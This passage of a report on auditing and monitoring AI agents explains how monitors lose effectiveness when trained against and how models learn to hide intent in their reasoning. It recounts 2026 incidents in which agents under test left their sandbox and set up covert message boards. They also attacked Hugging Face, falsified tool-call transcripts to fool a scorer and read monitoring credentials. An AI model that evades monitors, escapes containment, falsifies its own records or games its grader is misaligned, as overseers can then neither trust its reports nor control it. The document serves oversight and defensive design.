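4. The auditor must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, which leaves "undecidable".

The argument works for a log of any length, because one can always add an unrecorded violation to a fully compliant history. But an agent's own log can still contradict a claim of compliance, for example by recording an email to a forbidden address.

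The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent can act without leaving a record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, so that an outsider can verify the program that records them. This would make unrecorded actions much harder, though a stolen key or a route around the gateway could still allow them. They have not built this, and the auditor would have to rely on the hardware's evidence as well as the log.

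Zhao also requires a verdict that is never wrong, but professional auditors accept a small risk of error. An auditor might reasonably trust a log that had matched the gateway in a hundred surprise checks. The proof does not rule this out, but most of the evidence that the log is complete would then come from the gateway.

Zhao also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, yet the altered version of aider shows that a harness can invent log entries. This possibility is no reason to trust the party's own log more, and it weakens some contradictions. In the email example, part of the evidence that the agent sent the unapproved email is the agent's own log entry, which could have been invented.

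The assumption most likely to fail at the example firm is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. If an agent runs with an engineer's credentials, it may be able to approve its own request. Zhao also assumes that independent writers are accurate, so if a gateway loses events during an outage, its records can't support a claim about that period.

### Rewriting one of the firm's claims

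Suppose the example firm's website states: "A person approves every change our AI agents make to customer data." In auditable form, the claim could look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Database policy, version 1: before an agent changes the live customer database, an engineer who did not start the agent must approve the exact command |
| Actions and period | Every change that a coding agent made to that database from 1 to 30 November 2026; copies and exports are outside the claim |
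| Records and writers | Change log, written by the database and run by IT; approval log, written by the authorisation server and run by security; agent log, written by the harness and run by engineering |
| Contradicted if | The change log shows a change by an agent, and a complete approval log has no earlier approval for it |
| Supported if | The change log is complete, and every change by an agent has an earlier approval for the same command |
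| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds; the auditor names the missing record |
| Cannot be established | Whether the engineer understood the command |

Suppose the database recorded 140 changes by agents in November, the authorisation server has an approval for each, and the harness recorded only 139. The claim that every change by agents was approved is still supported if the change log is complete and the agents could not have used anyone else's account. The missing harness entry would contradict a different claim, that the harness logs every change, and the firm needs to find out why the entry is missing.

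If the server had only 139 approvals, that would contradict the claim, even though more than 99 per cent of the changes complied. A firm that wants to allow rare exceptions has to state the limit in advance.

The website could then say, "In November 2026, every change our coding agents made to the live customer database was approved by an engineer who had not started the agent." This is less impressive than the original, but a customer's auditor could check it.

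### Actions that no independent record covers

The firm could not support a broader claim that it logs everything its agents do, because some actions reach no independent recorder. A harness may record that an agent ran a script but not which files the script read or which websites it contacted. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system) and network traffic of an agent and every program it started. They ran 77 tasks three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18 per cent of cases and read the grading files in 7 per cent.

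A fuller record does not guarantee that anyone will notice what matters. In one study, general security rules detected four of the five kinds of attack tried but missed the fifth. They raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

Messages that agents send each other and notes they save for later may never leave the firm's own software. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, would place recorders on both of these channels as well as at model and tool calls. Because entries would be numbered, a gap in the sequence would reveal a missing one. *HANSARD* acknowledges that this works only on channels that pass through a recorder.

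For calls to outside services, the service could be the second writer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The agent's operator could then neither forge nor delete the receipt. But actions that call no service, such as deleting a local file, produce no receipt, and a dishonest service could collude with the operator. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Until services issue them, the example firm can ask for records its suppliers already keep, such as a payment company's monthly statement.

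### Shared accounts and shared administrators

Shared accounts can make a complete record useless for testing a particular claim. If engineers and agents share a database account, the change log may contain all 140 changes without showing which ones the agents made. The firm should give agents their own accounts and keep engineers' credentials off the machines where agents run. One account for all agents would be enough to test the November claim, but identifying which agent made a change requires a separate account for each agent.

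The second writer also adds little if the same administrators control both records. In their early runs, Dai and colleagues gave both ledger writers the same database login. The harnesses inherited the connection details, so they could have added false entries to the ledger. None did, and later runs used separate logins. Even then, whoever owned the database could remove its protections and rewrite the ledger.

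The model provider's copies can expose such a rewrite, but they may be incomplete. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 model calls, or 73 per cent. The copies also cover only what passed between the harness and the model, so they can't show what a command did to a database.

At the example firm, IT runs both the model gateway and the central log store. An IT administrator could remove an event from both before the next witnessed checkpoint, and comparing the two would not reveal the deletion. The firm should therefore also compare them with the authorisation server's log, which the security team runs, and with the engineers' operational copy. Internal audit should choose the records and run the comparison, because it controls none of these sources.

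## Keeping monitors out of training and release pipelines

A firm can have complete records and an independent security team and still lose the use of its monitor, because its engineers keep adjusting the agents until the alerts stop. Three separations reduce this risk:

- Developers do not use the monitor's verdict as a training reward, the score that reinforcement learning teaches a model to increase.
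- Developers cannot change the monitor's code, thresholds or alert routes without approval from someone outside their team.
- Someone else holds a set of tests that the developers never see.

A firm can have any of these without the others. For instance, it might guard the monitor's code but still feed the monitor's alerts into training. The example firm rents its models, so its supplier does most of the training. But the firm's engineers rewrite prompts, revise the harness and choose between models, and each of these can reduce the number of alerts.

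### Why an optimised measure stops measuring

A monitor detects signs of misbehaviour, such as a download command in a log. Agents that misbehave more usually show more signs, so the number of alerts is a fair guide to how much an agent misbehaves. Training on the alerts weakens that link because it rewards agents for showing fewer signs, whether or not they misbehave less. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

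*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that a monitor's score can fall while the behaviour continues. In one set of experiments, though, some models became honest while others hid what they did, depending partly on the strength of the detector and the strength of the training pressure.

Training a model to evade a monitor can severely weaken the monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training a small language model to pass the programming tests it was shown while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The monitor then caught only 1.4 per cent of the model's cheating. Further training of a different kind raised this to 54.5 per cent, but the monitor also flagged 20.1 per cent of the answers that did not cheat. The researchers distinguished cheating from real solutions by using other tests of the same programs,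 which they had withheld from the model.

### How repeated repairs leave silent faults

Suppose a monitor finds 1,000 faults in a model, and the developer retrains the model until none of them raises an alert. In each round, a fault that still raises an alert has a 0.7 probability of disappearing, a 0.1 probability of merely becoming invisible to the monitor, and a 0.2 probability of staying visible. These probabilities are invented. On average, the faults would develop like this:

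| Round | Removed so far | Hidden so far | Still visible | Share of remaining faults the monitor detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 700 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 2 | 840 | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 868 | 124 | 8 | 6% |
| When the alerts stop | 875 | 125 | 0 | 0% |

The hidden share is the sum of what each round hides:

0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2² × 0.1 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%

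The retraining removed 875 faults, but 125 remain. The monitor now raises no alerts, so the developer can't tell this result from a complete repair.

If r is the probability of removing a fault in one round and h the probability of hiding it, the silent share is h/(r + h). The probability that a fault stays visible affects only the number of rounds. With r at 0.7, reducing h from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the silent share from 12.5 to 1.4 per cent. A developer rarely knows h, because measuring it requires another way to find the faults that the monitor misses. The calculation also assumes that h stays constant and that no later round removes a hidden fault by luck.

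### Choosing among models

Picking the model with the fewest alerts has a similar effect, even if nobody trains on the monitor. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate versions. Twenty are sound, 70 have a fault that the monitor detects, and ten have a fault that it misses. The developer discards every version that raises an alert, which leaves 30, ten of them faulty. The share with an undetected fault has risen from 10 to 33 per cent, although no version has changed. The monitor detected 70 of the 80 faulty versions, but none of the ten that remain.

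Selecting versions by their monitor scores is usually a weaker pressure than training on those scores, because it reveals less about the monitor. Choosing one version from 16 reveals at most as much as four yes-or-no answers (2⁴ = 16), while a training run with a million scored episodes can reveal as much as a million. But a team that tries a new version every day for a year and keeps whichever scores best will still gradually come to favor versions whose faults the monitor misses.

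A release decision is also a form of selection. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model follows people's intentions. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) that the company hopes to train later models from the same base. Blocking the release was sensible, but if OpenAI judges the later models by the same tests, a pass will be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time. The next candidate therefore needs some tests that were not used in developing it.

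### Graders and model reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text is useful to a monitor because, if nobody trains the reasoning directly, it may contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that penalising such intentions in a model's reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

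OpenAI's current guidelines therefore advise that automated graders, the programs or models that score an agent's work during training, should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them. They also advise tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environment, so OpenAI does intend to train against bad actions. If a monitor of actions supplies those penalties, it can lose effectiveness in the same way as a monitor of reasoning.

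Reasoning can become less informative even if it is hidden from graders. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability much. GPT-6 Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to passages reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

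OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its own reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The first finding makes the second harder to interpret, because a monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's, half as many flags would mean the same amount of misbehaviour. These rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, but the number of flags alone can't show how much of the improvement is real.

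A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Hiding the reasoning from the grader would then do little good, because the monitor couldn't read it either.

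### Disclosed lapses

Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the reward system in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

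Redwood speculates that many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody had the job of checking all of them. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

Redwood thinks an audit of 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 samples include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98 per cent. If only 0.01 per cent are affected, the chance is about 1 per cent, and the auditor would need roughly 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance. Rare errors therefore need an automated check. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a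 recorded episode and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

OpenAI found a similar lapse when it scanned its past training runs with an automated detector it had built. The affected grader, which had access to the model's reasoning, had scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI concluded that the effect was probably small, because this access did not measurably change the grader's scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant.

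The reviewer mostly agreed, but noted that an average can hide a rare and important change. If a model had mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, that would be 15 in every million episodes overall. Training could have suppressed those mentions without moving the general score. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely that something like this had happened, putting the probability at perhaps 3 per cent. The published evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

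An outside assessor with access to the training records could resolve part of that doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's work at OpenAI includes testing the claims that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at it. The example firm can't inspect its supplier's training, but it can use the contract to ask the supplier whether any grader sees the reasoning, how the supplier checks this, and whether it will disclose a lapse.

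### Who may change the monitor

A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to training, such as somebody raising its threshold or sending its alerts to an unread mailbox. The example firm's rules should cover the monitor's code, thresholds, exemptions, model version, incoming data and alert routes. The earlier rule that a person in security must read any AI-written monitor code covers only the code.

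The firm could handle each change in five steps:

1. Anyone, including an engineer, may propose a change and give the reason.
2. A member of the security team who did not write the change runs the old and new versions on the same recorded day of agent activity.
3. That person reads a random sample of the alerts that the new version no longer raises.
4. A second member of the security team approves or rejects the change. Engineering can comment but has no vote.
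5. The deployment system puts the approved version live and records both names, the test results and the version's hash in the evidence log.

Suppose engineers complain that 300 alerts a day are too many, and a higher threshold would cut them to 120. The reviewer reads 60 of the 180 alerts that would disappear and finds three real problems. The change would miss about nine real problems a day (180 × 3/60). Security might reject it, or exempt only the harmless command that causes most of the false alarms.

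Alerts need careful routing because the developers often have to act first. OpenAI sends its highest-priority alerts to both its security and training teams, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). This lets the training team stop a run quickly without giving it the only copy of the alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With this limit, a team that wants to keep working gains nothing by leaving an alert unresolved. The firm's engineers should not be able to extend such a limit themselves.

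Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's guidelines name the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as the people who approve training. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. A firm could apply the same idea to its monitor by asking internal audit to approve any change that switches off a whole category of alert.

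### Tests that developers never see

A withheld test lets the firm estimate the hidden faults in the example above. If the test can find 60 per cent of the 125 silent faults, it will reveal 75, and the firm will know that the absence of alerts is misleading. But if the developers receive all 75 cases and retrain until the model passes this test too, they repeat the original problem with a second measure.

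Whoever holds the tests should keep the exact tasks, expected answers and scoring rules in an account that neither engineers nor agents can read. The tests should also come from a different source than the training examples. Redwood warns that if the same process generates both, training may mainly teach a model to recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and blocking further progress above a set level.

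Publishing a test also lets outsiders repeat its results. OpenAI has released datasets and code for measuring monitorability so that other developers can report comparable results, although some tests depend on private or restricted data. Published tests may later end up in training data, so a company needs private tests as well.

### The case against strict separation

Developers have a strong reason to want the monitor's findings because they can't repair a fault they don't know about. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose internal use revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the findings to build new tests, improve the model and add monitoring, and then restored limited access. A rule that kept those findings from developers would have left the failures in place. Likewise, refusing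 to retrain in the invented example would have left 1,000 faults instead of 125.

A monitor kept apart from development can also go out of date. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites work showing that a monitor trained on cheating that researchers requested may miss cheating that arises in reinforcement learning. At the example firm, if engineers renamed a tool or a telemetry field without telling the security team, the monitor's rules would miss it.

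Outside assessments go out of date quickly for the same reason. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI was already expanding it. They published a summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they found in its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

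Separation also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. A full duplicate of that monitor might need about as much again. Safety requirements also delay work. In August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused while it moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's newer requirements, which include a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, slow its releases. Most of these delays came from stronger containment and evidence requirements, so they do not show how much delay a separate monitor alone would cause. A small firm may still reasonably decide that it can't maintain two complete pipelines.

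These objections are good reasons to share findings, but they don't require the firm to share every finding or to let developers run the only monitor.

### Workable compromises

The most useful compromise is to run two monitors. Engineers see all the alerts from a development monitor and may use them to repair the agents. The security team runs a held-back monitor, either from another vendor or with different fixed rules, and engineers don't see its code or scores. If alerts fall by 80 per cent on the development monitor but only 10 per cent on the held-back one, the repairs have probably hidden more misbehaviour than they removed. OpenAI checks each run with several monitors, including older models, according to a comment apparently by the OpenAI employee who wrote *How we monitor internal coding agents*. Several monitors help less if developers can optimise against all of them.

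The held-back monitor can read a sample of calls instead of all of them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes its first screening to a more thorough reviewer. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the first screening can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. At the example firm, a 5 per cent sample would be 50,000 calls a day. If the sample contained two real problems that the development monitor had missed, the firm could expect about 40 in the full million, though an estimate from two cases is very rough. If monitoring every call cost $10,000 a month, monitoring the sample would cost about $500. The firm would use the sample to estimate how much the development monitor misses, and the development monitor would still have to check every call for danger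 in real time.

The firm can also limit how often engineers consult the withheld tests. It might allow one check before each major release and return only "pass" or "fail". With four major releases a year, engineers would learn at most four yes-or-no answers, far less than from a score after every edit. The people who hold the tests should replace some of them after each failure, because the repaired version may have adapted to the old ones.

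After a failure, engineers need more than a one-word result. A report by fault type could list 12 cases of agents making unauthorised downloads, all involving the package installer, while leaving out the transcripts and the rule that detected them. The engineers would then have to reproduce the fault, which might take a day longer. They can often fix it by removing a permission or closing a network route. This is better than retraining because an agent that can't make the download has no download to hide from the monitor. OpenAI makes a related division between investigators that look for security incidents requiring intervention and those that look for alignment problems, which Diario TI describes as behaviour worth studying.

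If an agent is damaging something, the security team should give engineers the full transcript at once and stop using that case as a withheld test. Losing one test does much less harm than leaving a customer database exposed.

Some changes to the monitor also can't wait for two reviewers. Suppose a faulty rule produces 20,000 false alerts in an hour and hides the real ones. The security engineer on duty could disable that rule alone, but the change would expire after 24 hours unless a second person approved it. The next working day, the reviewer would run a corrected rule over the activity from the period when the rule was off and check whether anything serious had happened. Internal audit should count these emergency changes each quarter, since a team that makes one every week has in effect stopped using the normal procedure.

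## Who held the records in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the break-in about a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators each published an account, so readers can compare who noticed what, from whose records, and how late.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its customers' models, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server for software packages. The outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about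 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The alerts before the attack

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
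- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and withdrew the agents' credentials. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new message board and internet access again.

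OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But a team had seen an agent use it in May, and responders had identified it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. "Failed to act on" fits better than "missed", since somebody at the company saw each of these three warnings.

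OpenAI also had a monitor that read agents' reasoning, but it focused on internal coding work rather than research runs such as this test. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. A page would also have helped only if it had received a firmer response than the alert of 27 June did.

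### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face detected the attack from its own security telemetry, in which a language model separates real signals from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to correlating several signals. The attack began on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off the agents' access on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

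When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was behind them. OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and concludes that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this exchange. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its own inquiry. OpenAI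 announced its role on 21 July.

Hugging Face could describe the attacker's actions but could not identify the attacker, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the attack. The two companies in effect compared two independently written records, but only by accident and nine days after the attack began.

The records also supported different conclusions about motive. A victim's log is good evidence of an attacker's actions but much weaker evidence of its motive. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which matched the company's platform logs with agent logs it had recovered from an outside machine. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was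 to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face also nearly lost time because the commercial models it first tried for the analysis would not process the attack data. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. The example firm should likewise have an analysis model that no outside supplier can block during an emergency.

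### What the outside investigators received

The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, each time after they had pointed out gaps or uncertainties in the data:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What they learned about the data |
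|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | They could not tell how complete the set was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The set held only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set was nearly complete, and some entries were false |

They also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away.

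As usual, METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also disclose that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their findings. Few auditors would admit to that kind of pressure, but readers should take it into account.

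In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, and it did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. The team therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of which employees saw which alert. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

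### Missing and false entries

The message board was a second record, so the investigators could check how complete the transcripts were without relying on OpenAI's word. They picked messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. With the 285 transcripts, they found the writer of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and found the writer of roughly 30 per cent. With the final set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely agent. They estimate that the data covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

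The larger set changed the findings as well as the numbers. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified tool calls, so that the transcript showed a false result or a different command from the one the machine ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such entries. The agents did this to convince the scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. Every case the team found was a small and obvious trial, but the team could not rule out subtler ones.

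OpenAI's technical report states that no observed attempt to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may have meant other attempts, made during training, or its monitors may read a different copy of the records. Neither report explains the discrepancy. A second recorder outside the agents' machines could settle the question for any particular command.

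OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that ran it. The investigators saw that agents had tried and failed to delete messages before 13 July. They think tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out, because they had no transcripts from the following week, when deletion would have been easier.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct all the times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent checked the clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A collector that timestamps each event on arrival would have made these estimates unnecessary.

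The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, the attacking agent had labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and the model described the change without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. A model from another vendor could at least have checked a sample of its work.

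### The other incidents

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. If it first learned of the access in August, it waited between 10 and 40 days to report it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Cases involving Meta's and Google's models arose at Irregular, an outside testing firm, and the companies divided responsibility for watching the models.

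| Event | First party to notice | Source of the record | Delay to detection | Delay to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet through the package server, 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Not established | A few days at most | 71 days at most |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, 26 June | OpenAI's security responders | OpenAI's security monitoring | 1 day to the first alert; 9 days to recognising the takeover | 10 days to the software's maker; 40 at most to the public |
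| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | Its own security telemetry | About 2 days | 5 days |
| OpenAI's role in that attack | OpenAI | Credentials in the agents' files, matched with Hugging Face's records | 9 days | 10 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal, 18 June | Not established; OpenAI knew in August | Not established | 74 days at most | 84 days, to the government |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Not established | Not established | Not established | 91 to 120 days for an event in April |
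| Meta and Google models at Irregular | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The public delays in the first two rows run to OpenAI's Black Hat talk on 5 August.

These delays probably understate the problem, because they exclude incidents that nobody has noticed. The sample also favours victims with good detection and developers willing to publish. Hugging Face had an AI system reading its telemetry, whereas a smaller company might never have noticed the same attack. The table can't show how often agents break out or which developer has the worst record.

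### Which failures separation could have altered

The route to the internet was a containment failure that an independent monitor could have reported sooner, but only better network controls would have closed it. The alert behind the 27 June decision worked and people investigated it, so the failure there was one of judgement. A team with no interest in the test results might have stopped the run, but OpenAI's report does not establish that an interest in the results influenced the on-call staff.

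Separate teams could have made the next failure worse. What staff learned in May and June did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, and every additional team creates another handover where information can get lost. The example firm should keep one incident file that responders in every department can search. Sharing responsibility with an outside testing firm carries a similar risk, because each company may assume the other is watching. The contract should name who receives the alerts and who can stop the test.

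Separation of duties would have helped most by protecting the evidence. Agents could falsify entries in their own transcripts, and by 19 July they had administrator rights over the systems that held their messages. That day, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert and nearly three hours before responders began to stop the tests, they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials against the tool. But a monitor is poorly separated from agents that can obtain its credentials, so the example firm should keep such credentials in an account that the agents' network cannot reach.

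In the Medicare case, the known part of the delay came after OpenAI had learned of the access, so a better log would not have shortened it. An outside party that held the same evidence and had a duty to disclose it might have reported the access sooner.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to reinforcement learning and tests of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that check whether the alarms work. Staff will be able to halt every run of a given test across the company. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if the people it pages do not respond.

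A new response protocol will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and who may decide to pause the work. The protocol probably addresses the May and June failures more directly than the extra sensors do, because people had already seen the warnings.

The published plan does not mention tamper-evident logs or copies of the evidence outside OpenAI's control. If agents again gained control of a server that held evidence, as they did with the message board's server, investigators could have the same doubts about whether anything had been deleted.

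Outsiders have since seen more of the monitoring through METR and Redwood's October review. Apollo, whose embedded assessment covers monitoring records, may be able to check whether the new alerts reach people who act on them.

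## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

The example firm now has a duty matrix, a read-only monitor, a witnessed log and a second writer, but nobody has yet tried to defeat them. Its board could order an acceptance test before telling customers that the arrangement works. Internal audit could run most of the test in a week.

### Published guidance on testing controls

NIST (2022) publishes SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing its security controls. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts it for organisations that hold sensitive government data. An assessor can examine documents, settings and logs, interview the people responsible, or test a mechanism by operating it and comparing the result with what should happen. Suppose the firm's policy forbids administrators to delete log entries. Even if the policy is clear and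 every administrator knows it, the delete command might still work, and only a test would reveal that.

Ross and Pillitteri use two verdicts, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second applies both when a control failed and when the assessor couldn't get enough information, so the firm's report should state which happened. They set no minimum number of items to check and allow developers and system owners to carry out assessments, so a developer could follow the whole procedure while checking its own log.

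The firm should write down each pass mark before testing, because someone who has already seen a result might well choose a mark that the result meets. When Dai and colleagues used an AI model to audit agent frameworks, they decided in advance that people had to agree with at least 80 per cent of a sample of its verdicts. Two people agreed with 26 of 33 (79 per cent), one too few, and the researchers made no claims about the properties in that sample.

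### Permissions

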